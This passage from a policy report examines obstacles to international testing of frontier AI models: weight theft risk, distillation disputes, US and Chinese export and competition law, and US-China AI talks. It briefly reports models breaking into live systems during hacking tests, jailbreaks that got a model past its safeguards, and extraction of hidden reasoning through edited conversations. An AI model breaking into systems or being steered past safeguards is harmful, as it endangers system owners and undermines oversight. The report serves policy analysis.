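An international laboratory with its own copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a danger in themselves, since excellent security at one site does not help if another site protects the same file less well. It recommends keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. *Security Architecture* goes further and confines each sealed zone to a single facility, which would be awkward for an institution whose members each want their own site.

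A developer must also rely on the competence of whoever runs the other site. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up. The incident shows that a developer can suffer from someone else's error, although it did not involve the theft of weights. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires such evaluators to confirm before every test that their systems are isolated. Anthropic also reduced its own employees' standing access to systems that hold weights.

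Staffing is another difficulty. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk, and some thought that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights. An international laboratory would want researchers from all its members. No single government could vet them all to its own standard, so each would have to trust the others' checks. Companies already have this problem on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic let about 50,000 people use models without those filters and left their vetting to outside vendors, many of which did not screen well enough. Those people had far less access than someone holding the weights would, but an international laboratory's vetting would have the same weakness.

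Member states have intelligence services, and one of those states would host the laboratory. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that has to work in secret. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services are willing to act against targets on their own soil. A developer that is comfortable keeping its weights within its own government's reach may be less willing to keep them on another government's territory.

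Each additional site that holds a copy of a model raises the chance of a breach. Suppose five hosts each hold a copy, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Over ten years it rises to 92 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single host. For the five together to be as safe as one such host, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about 1 per cent.

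Nobody knows the real figure, and the risks at each host would not be fully independent. If all the hosts used the same equipment and one flaw opened every site, the combined risk would be closer to 5 per cent than to 23 per cent. On the other hand, some hosts would be less secure than others, and a thief would target the least secure.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests a way round this, in which nine founding countries each hold one part of an encrypted model and nobody can decrypt it unless two-thirds of them agree. A thief would then need the cooperation of six countries, or six successful thefts. Assuming the same 5 per cent risk at each, the chance of losing six or more parts in a year is about one in a million. This would protect a stored model very well, but running the model or studying its internal activity means putting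 the weights back together in a working computer, which needs the same protection as before. The proposal also leaves China out of the founding group, so it does not show how rivals could share such a system.

### Whether a shared facility could be safer

Supporters of joint projects can reply that a purpose-built site with government help might protect weights better than a developer whose own security is at SL2 or a little above. Belfield argues that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together at a few facilities with extensive security, and that this would be safer than leaving the work to separate companies. According to Forethought's analysis, more participants could make an international project less secure than a purely American one, but government involvement could make it more secure than a private company.

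The argument is sound for a project that replaces the companies' own work, as Belfield's eventually would, because the weights would move from a less secure site to a more secure one. But a safety laboratory would usually get a second copy while the developer kept the first to serve its customers. The second copy would not make the first harder to steal, so the total risk of theft would rise however secure the laboratory was.

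Sharing weights with a laboratory may not raise the risk of losing them by much. If the developer has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year and the laboratory has a 1 per cent chance, the combined risk is 20.8 per cent. A developer in that position would have a weak case for refusing on security grounds alone. But if the developer reduces its own risk to 1 per cent, sharing with the same laboratory almost doubles the total risk. The objection to sharing weights therefore becomes stronger as developers get better at protecting them, as most plans for SL5 intend.

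If China already had a model's weights, keeping Chinese researchers away from that model would achieve less. Keeping the weights from criminals and other governments would still matter, and a developer could hardly be expected to plan around a theft that nobody has shown took place.

A laboratory could also ask for older, less valuable weights, since some interpretability research may not need the newest models. Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier that one better than a two-year-old closed model would probably be free to download, so a thief would gain little from stealing the closed model. A developer might agree to share a model that old, but by then the laboratory could study an open-weight model of similar ability without asking permission.

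## Trade secrets and copying: what a model's answers give away

Developers want to keep more than their weights secret. They often call all of this "intellectual property" (IP), but an outside test exposes some parts of it far more than others.

Besides the weights, IP includes which texts the developer chose for training and how its engineers set up each stage. It also includes the model's architecture and the filters, tools and hidden instructions around the model. Developers want to hide what their next model can do and when it will be ready. The model's outputs are also IP, and a rival can use them as training material.

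Developers sell a model's outputs to anyone with an account, so they cannot keep those outputs secret and can only try to control what customers do with them. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reports that most leading providers of closed models forbid distillation.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model, the "student", to get better at repairing software. Its engineers write tens of thousands of prompts asking for repairs, often by varying a few templates. They send these prompts to a stronger model, the "teacher", through its ordinary paid service. They discard the poor answers, perhaps after running each repaired program to see if it works, and then train the student to predict each remaining answer from its prompt.

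Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, because the student needs only examples of what to write. The student can have a different size and architecture. Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who says that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of American models. That is an exaggeration, because a thief with the weights has the whole model, while a distiller gets some of its abilities and still has to train a model.

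The teacher can also mark the student's work or invent tasks for it to practise on. But distillation has limits, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay whose author worked on the open model Olmo 3. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make the student worse, and finding out which ones help takes research. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The student has to make these attempts itself, which uses a lot of compute.

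An older and more exact form of distillation uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. Suppose the teacher gives "because" a 60 per cent chance of coming next, "since" 30 per cent and all other words 10 per cent. The student learns from all these probabilities, rather than only from the one word that appears in a written answer. Interconnects notes that commercial services don't reveal enough for this method. Grey-box access, which some testers want, could reveal enough.

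### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI said early in 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, and Liu reports that OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to a US House committee in February 2026. That month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers that open new accounts as fast as Anthropic bans the old ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

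The White House memo of April 2026 mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* reports nearly 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, and notes that Alibaba obtained no weights, source code or training data.

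In their September warning, the American security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not accuse Beijing of ordering them. Two days later Anthropic published new counts and blamed seven Chinese laboratories. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

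The table gives Anthropic's counts for individual companies. The September figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company accused | Published | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Not given |
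| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | September | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | September | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the table does not rank the companies, and the two Alibaba figures overlap in time.

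All these counts come from Anthropic, which has the logs but also an interest in the outcome, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and presents distillation as a further reason for them. It says it identified the companies behind the February campaigns from internet addresses and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it without the logs.

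The counts also don't measure how much the copying helped. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Some of the traffic may therefore have had little to do with training. Interconnects, responding to the February figures, expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. It thought the other two campaigns were large enough to improve a model noticeably, but doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. The September counts are much larger, so this assessment may now understate the effect of the copying.

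The Next Web reports that none of the six companies named by the agencies responded to requests for comment. China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and EconoTimes quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson who called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". None of these general denials offers another explanation for the traffic Anthropic describes.

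Tian also calls distillation a widely adopted technique, and American companies agree. Anthropic describes it as legitimate in itself and says frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In July 2026, AI News (2026) reported that two dozen companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, had signed an open letter defending distillation. They wanted the law to address unlawful copying of closed models without restricting the technique. Some signatories sell the hardware that open-weight models run on, so they have a commercial reason to want loose rules.

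The dispute is therefore mostly about permission. Chinese companies have not all behaved alike. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

### A test of 50,000 exchanges

An international body that tested a model with 10,000 prompts, asking each one five times, would hold 50,000 exchanges. That is a third of DeepSeek's February count, which Interconnects considered too small to matter, and about 0.4 per cent of MiniMax's. Exame reports that the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have collected 50,000 exchanges in about 24 minutes.

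The test would also produce little text compared with a training dataset. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per exchange, which would total 0.5 to 1.25 billion tokens. That would be 2.5 to 6 per cent of the example answers used at one stage of Olmo 3's training, which contained about 20 billion tokens. Many test answers would be much shorter than Interconnects assumes. The five answers to each prompt would also resemble one another, which makes them less useful than answers to 50,000 different prompts.

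But testing an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can produce far more traffic. If each attempt took 100 exchanges, the same 50,000 attempts would produce 5 million exchanges, more than Moonshot's February count. Those exchanges would also record the skills that distillers most want. Anthropic found that all three February campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and a test of hacking ability involves all of these.

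Smaller amounts of test traffic could also matter if the model had an ability that no model on sale could match. Interconnects notes that a little data from the best model in a field can greatly help a developer that has not yet built its own training process for that field. Test answers from a "helpful-only" model might contain working attacks that the public product would refuse to write. Multiple-choice answers from a model already on sale would be of little use to a rival.

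This traffic helps a rival only if it gets out of the testing body. A developer would therefore want to know who can read the stored answers, how long the body keeps them, and whether any of its staff also work for a competitor.

### What testers learn besides the answers

Reasoning text is probably the most valuable material a tester can get beyond the answers themselves. Distillers want it as much as testers do, because it teaches the student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic describes DeepSeek prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. A tester with access to the original text would not need to reconstruct it.

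A tester also learns what a model can do before the public does. The MiniMax campaign gives some idea of how valuable this is, because when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Even without an unreleased model's answers, a rival could benefit from hearing that the model can do something new, because it would know the goal was achievable and might move researchers onto it.

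Testers also look for weak points, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Criminals can use these prompts until the developer fixes the flaw, and American officials allege that distillers use them to expose hidden reasoning. A complete report on a model's weaknesses could therefore make the public version of the model easier to copy.

Testers can learn little about a model's training methods from its answers. They usually learn about these methods from documents and conversations with the developer's staff, when they ask how the developer trained the model so they can interpret a result. An engineer can remember a useful method long after returning the documents.

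### What protection costs the test

A confidentiality agreement is the simplest protection. Terms of service did little to stop people with false names and disposable accounts, but a known institution that broke an agreement could lose its reputation and future access. Confidentiality also makes the findings harder to check, because other scientists can't see the prompts and answers behind them. It may also stop testers from warning one company about a weakness they found in another's model, even when both models have it. The law may limit such warnings too.

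Query limits can make a test miss abilities. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of five, a single attempt has an 80 per cent chance of missing the ability, and five attempts have a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Cutting the test from 50,000 exchanges to 10,000 would weaken it considerably and hardly protect the developer, since 50,000 is already a small number. A limit just above what the testers need would barely hinder them but would still stop someone who stole their login from collecting millions of answers.

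Developers can also hide the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, but users could sometimes get Claude to reveal it by editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic now blocks requests with such edits unless the user agrees to drop the affected reasoning. This applies to all accounts on its newest models and to new accounts on several others.

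This can get in the way of an honest test. A tester might edit a conversation to see how an agent behaves after a command appears to have failed. Under the new rule, the tester would get either an error message or an answer from a model that no longer had access to its earlier reasoning and so might behave differently. A developer could exempt approved testers, but would then have to trust them with the technique it was trying to block.

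EconoTimes reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, while its filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. At that rate, a test of 50,000 exchanges would lose fewer than 50. The real loss could be larger, because Anthropic identifies distillation by looking for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities, and a test suite looks much the same.

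Secretly changing the answers does more damage. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a safeguard that silently degraded Claude Fable 5's answers when it flagged possible distillation, according to Goargula AI News (2026). Researchers had objected that this could corrupt evaluations. A tester might conclude that the model lacked a dangerous ability when the safeguard had only made its answers worse. Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to an older model, which at least lets testers discard the affected results.

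Three months later the American agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling the suspects. The Next Web reports that the agencies also advised informing legitimate researchers. It points out, however, that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. An international body would need a firm promise that it was receiving the model's unaltered answers, and ideally a way to check.

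A testing body can also keep the details private and publish only a summary. This protects prompts and weak points well, but a verdict of "below the danger level" does not show whether the model fell far short or missed the level by one task, so member governments would have to trust the testers' judgement. Even a summary can reveal an unreleased ability. The body could hold the summary back until the model goes on sale, but whoever decides on the release needs to see it first.

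### What remains when the weights stay with the developer

Keeping the weights at home also protects the training data and most of the training methods, as long as testers only put questions to the model. It does not prevent distillation, which means training another model on the answers. But testing a model already on sale gives a distiller very little that it could not buy, so fear of copying is a weak reason to refuse the test. The objection is stronger for an unreleased model, especially if testers see its reasoning text or output probabilities.

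A tester who only asks a model questions learns much less about how a company builds its models than an inspector who reads training records and interviews engineers. An inspectorate may therefore have more trouble with trade secrets than a testing body.

Giving a laboratory the weights of an older closed model also exposes that model to distillation. Anyone who holds the weights can generate unlimited answers, along with the probabilities behind every word, and the developer can't stop them by banning an account. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* claims that leading American developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

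Chinese developers that publish their weights have less to lose from a test, though they may still want to protect their training methods and unreleased models. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. If it does, their developers would have the same reasons as American companies to limit what a foreign tester sees.

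## What export-control, sanctions and competition law allow rivals to share

A developer willing to let an international body test its models may still need a government's permission. Export-control law limits what it can give to foreigners, sanctions restrict its dealings with listed companies, and competition law limits the agreements it can make with rivals. American law matters most for closed models because most of their developers are American, but Chinese developers are subject to China's export rules.

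### American export control

US export law covers goods, software and technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Commerce Department decides what needs a licence, and for which countries, customers or uses. The rules still apply once an American item is abroad, so a laboratory in Geneva might need a licence to pass one on to a Chinese company. They also apply within the United States. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, this counts as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident. An international laboratory in the United States would therefore have to check the nationality of everyone who saw controlled material.

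Published information generally falls outside these rules. Anyone can share a test method that is free to download, or the weights of an open-weight model.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added an export control on the weights of closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and officials would normally have refused licences for countries outside a short favoured list. The rule exempted any closed model that had taken less computing to train than the largest open-weight model. As open-weight models grew larger, developers could therefore have exported older closed models without a licence.

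The Commerce Department did not think any existing model met the rule's threshold. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed the rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule would have mattered to a laboratory that wanted its own copy of a model, but much less to a tester using an interface, because it controlled weights and did not mention access to models.

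### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access itself. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

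On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model anywhere. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), also covered access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

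Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a rule on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the second rule had some factual basis here, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knew of no precedent for using it against all foreigners worldwide.

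Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and argued that it did not need one. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped legally required consultation and public notice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

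The department relaxed the order on 26 June, letting listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and computing power for testing them. The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to issue the order.

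The order shows that keeping weights in the country does not remove the legal obstacle. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before release. As the letter was worded, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's foreign staff continue testing after 12 June, even though they had never held the weights.

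### Whether a remote test is an export

For years, the accepted view was that a foreigner who uses software over the internet does not receive an export unless code or technology changes hands. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions to this effect, issued between 2009 and 2014, on which companies have relied ever since. Under these opinions, a tester in Geneva who sends questions to a model in Virginia would not receive an export, because the tester gets only the answers. The June letter nevertheless treated this kind of access as a release of controlled technology.

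The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the department clearer authority to regulate a foreigner's use of an American item over a network. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported at the end of July that the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies renting advanced chips, though IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* suggests the bill could also affect how the department treats AI models. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department does not yet have the power it claimed in June.

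In November 2026 the department went ahead with a rule on rented chips anyway. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* relays a calculation that puts this amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. The rule does not cover a tester who sends questions to a model, but it would affect a joint laboratory wanting to share a large number of American chips with a Chinese developer.

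Ordinary remote testing therefore probably needs no licence at present, unless the department has sent the developer a letter. But the department could send one halfway through a test, and an international body would be unwise to rely on the older opinions. The body could ask in advance for an exemption, like the one for trusted partners, that names it and covers its staff of every nationality. The government would have to agree, and Kessler has told Congress that developers now know the government can limit the spread of models if they do not cooperate with its own early-testing system.

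Telling foreigners the results is less risky than letting them use the model. A statement that a model completed seven hacking tasks out of ten does not help anyone build the model, so it is hard to see how it could count as technology. An explanation of why the model did so well might count if it described the training in enough detail to help another developer. If the department controlled that technology, an engineer could make a deemed export by answering a foreign tester's question. A report that contains working attack code could come under separate controls on hacking technology.

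### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other bodies that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. Giving a listed company an American item usually requires a licence from the Commerce Department, which often presumes that it will refuse. Even ordinary software and unpublished technical information can require a licence, though other companies in the same country could receive them without one. The list is less severe than the Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes assets and prohibits almost all dealings with anyone on it.

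The US Commerce Department added Huawei and SenseTime to the Entity List in 2019, Zhipu in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, in March 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba were not on the list in October 2025, and S&P Global reported in July 2026 that the department had added nobody after that, the longest gap since 2008. A rule restricting all Chinese developers would therefore be stricter than the list requires.

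The restrictions apply to what a listed company receives, so an American tester can download one of Zhipu's open-weight models, test it and publish the results. The tester would probably need a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished test program or detailed advice on how to fix a flaw. Zhipu could submit its models for testing but would have difficulty helping to design the tests.

In May 2025 the department also warned that a foreign company could be added to the list if it trained AI models for Chinese companies that might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The host of a joint laboratory that planned to train models with a Chinese developer would want to settle this with Washington first.

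The United States has already made an exception for technical cooperation with companies on its Entity List. After the Commerce Department added Huawei to the list in May 2019, American engineers did not know what they could safely discuss at international telecommunications standards meetings, where Huawei was an important participant. Some companies held back, which risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards. In June 2020 the department allowed companies to share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence to help develop a standard. In September 2022 it extended the exception to other listed companies and to some software.

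This exception could help an international body develop test methods. For example, participants from Anthropic and Zhipu might discuss how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task before testers conclude that it cannot succeed. But the exception applies only if the resulting standard is meant to be published, so it would not cover test questions that must remain secret. It also would not give a listed company access to another developer's closed model. The department could write a similar exception for safety incidents, but its record suggests this could take time. The first exception came thirteen months after Huawei's listing, and other listed companies waited more than two years longer.

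### What Chinese developers may send abroad

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires licences to export listed goods, technologies and related data. It also applies when a Chinese company or citizen gives a controlled item to a foreigner, much like the American rule on deemed exports. A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

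China's government can change its export-control catalogue when a particular deal worries it. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for recommending content to individual users. ByteDance applied for an export licence the following month. If a Chinese developer promised a foreign tester access to its training methods, the government could similarly add those methods to the catalogue before the developer provided access.

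China also restricts the export of data. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. This broad category covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company also needs approval to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as either. These rules would be more likely to apply to an inspectorate that asked for training records and user logs than to a tester who only needed a model's answers.

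Chinese developers have published the weights of many models, so China's rules have not prevented the export of weights. If China requires its most capable models to be closed, as MacCarthy expects, outside access to them will depend much more on how officials apply these rules.

### Competition law

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It also binds foreign companies when an agreement affects the American market. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever reasons the companies give. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that most joint safety work would probably survive this test, but that fear of an investigation can be enough to stop companies from trying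 it.

A joint pause is the hardest case. If three developers agree to stop work on a type of model whenever one of them finds that it can help to make a biological weapon, they may have an excellent reason, but they have also agreed to produce less. Felstead notes that courts regard limits on output as a classic restraint of trade. A company that pauses alone avoids this problem because it has made no agreement. OpenAI's position is in between, because its charter commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, which starts to look like an agreement.

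Developers can also breach competition law by exchanging information without agreeing on anything. If one company knows that its rival's next model will not be ready until autumn, it can delay its own model or keep its prices high. Chip-buying plans are also sensitive because they show how many customers a rival will be able to serve. An international tester would learn some release dates by scheduling its work. It could keep those dates from other developers, but an employee seconded from a rival should not handle the schedule.

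Accident reports and testing methods are safer to share, because rivals can learn little from them about future prices or products. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a voluntary information exchange among its members, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Companies can agree on such a scale without telling each other when they will release a model.

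Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, surveys ways of reducing the legal uncertainty, and his 2026 article develops several of them:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already ensures that courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements to limit output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses after a specified danger appears, with a process for reviewing them.
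- Congress could copy the competition-law exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. An AI version could cover dangerous abilities and failed safeguards.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research. This would not need a new law.

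A developer can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, though Felstead considers this more burdensome. None of these measures would protect companies from competition authorities in Europe or China, so an international body would need similar assurances there.

Critics worry that such exemptions would entrench the largest firms. If the leading developers write the tests, they can choose ones they already pass and a smaller company cannot afford to run. A joint pause could be worse, because it would protect the leaders' existing products while a challenger had to stop work on a better one. Felstead accepts that concentration in the AI industry is a legitimate concern and does not want to exempt developers from competition law in general.

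This objection is much stronger against pauses than against sharing incident reports. A small developer gains from learning about a rival's accident if it can join the exchange. Governments could make open membership and published test methods conditions of the exemption, and let an outside body decide when a pause starts and ends. Those conditions would not remove the advantage of a firm that already had the best model on sale when the pause began.

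The table shows how American law would probably treat five things an American developer might share with an international body or, through it, with other developers. Chinese developers would also have to check China's export and data rules.

| Item | Export control | If a recipient is on the Entity List | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Usually no licence, unless they contain controlled technology | No licence if published; probably needed for unpublished test software | Low risk |
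| Scores | Usually no licence | Probably no licence for a score alone | Low risk for released models; higher if rivals learn about unreleased ones |
| Incident reports | Usually no licence, but attack code or design details may need one | No licence if published; may be needed for unpublished technical detail | Low risk if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Internal access | Unsettled for remote use; controlled technical detail needs a licence | Licence probably needed | Low risk if only the testers see the results; higher if rivals do |
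| Weights of a closed model | No specific rule since November 2026, but the Commerce Department can require a licence by letter | Licence probably needed | Depends on the agreement; joint research is safer than a deal that limits competition |

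## American and Chinese governments at one table, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments could remove many of these legal obstacles if they both wanted an international testing body. Their officials have discussed AI several times since 2023. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither promise requires AI companies to do anything.

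### From Bletchley to Paris

China attended the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading Western developers to cooperate on testing new models, including before release.

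American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, China signed a declaration on "inclusive" AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States refused.

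### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and planned new bodies for trade and investment, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trade negotiators prepared the specific agreements on AI, which came in September. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side at talks in New York on 20 September, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. He Lifeng and Bessent also discussed AI, in what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

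The AI talks had therefore moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to officials who also negotiate tariffs. This gives the talks powerful sponsors, but a trade dispute could interrupt them. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

On 25 September the White House published the results of the Washington summit. They included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same two arrangements as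 the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

The White House gave no start date for the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Lack of time may have been one reason. Chinese participants told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the tight schedule had led them to put off the specific questions until November. According to the account's report, carried by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the next round was expected to cover a shared scale of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries.

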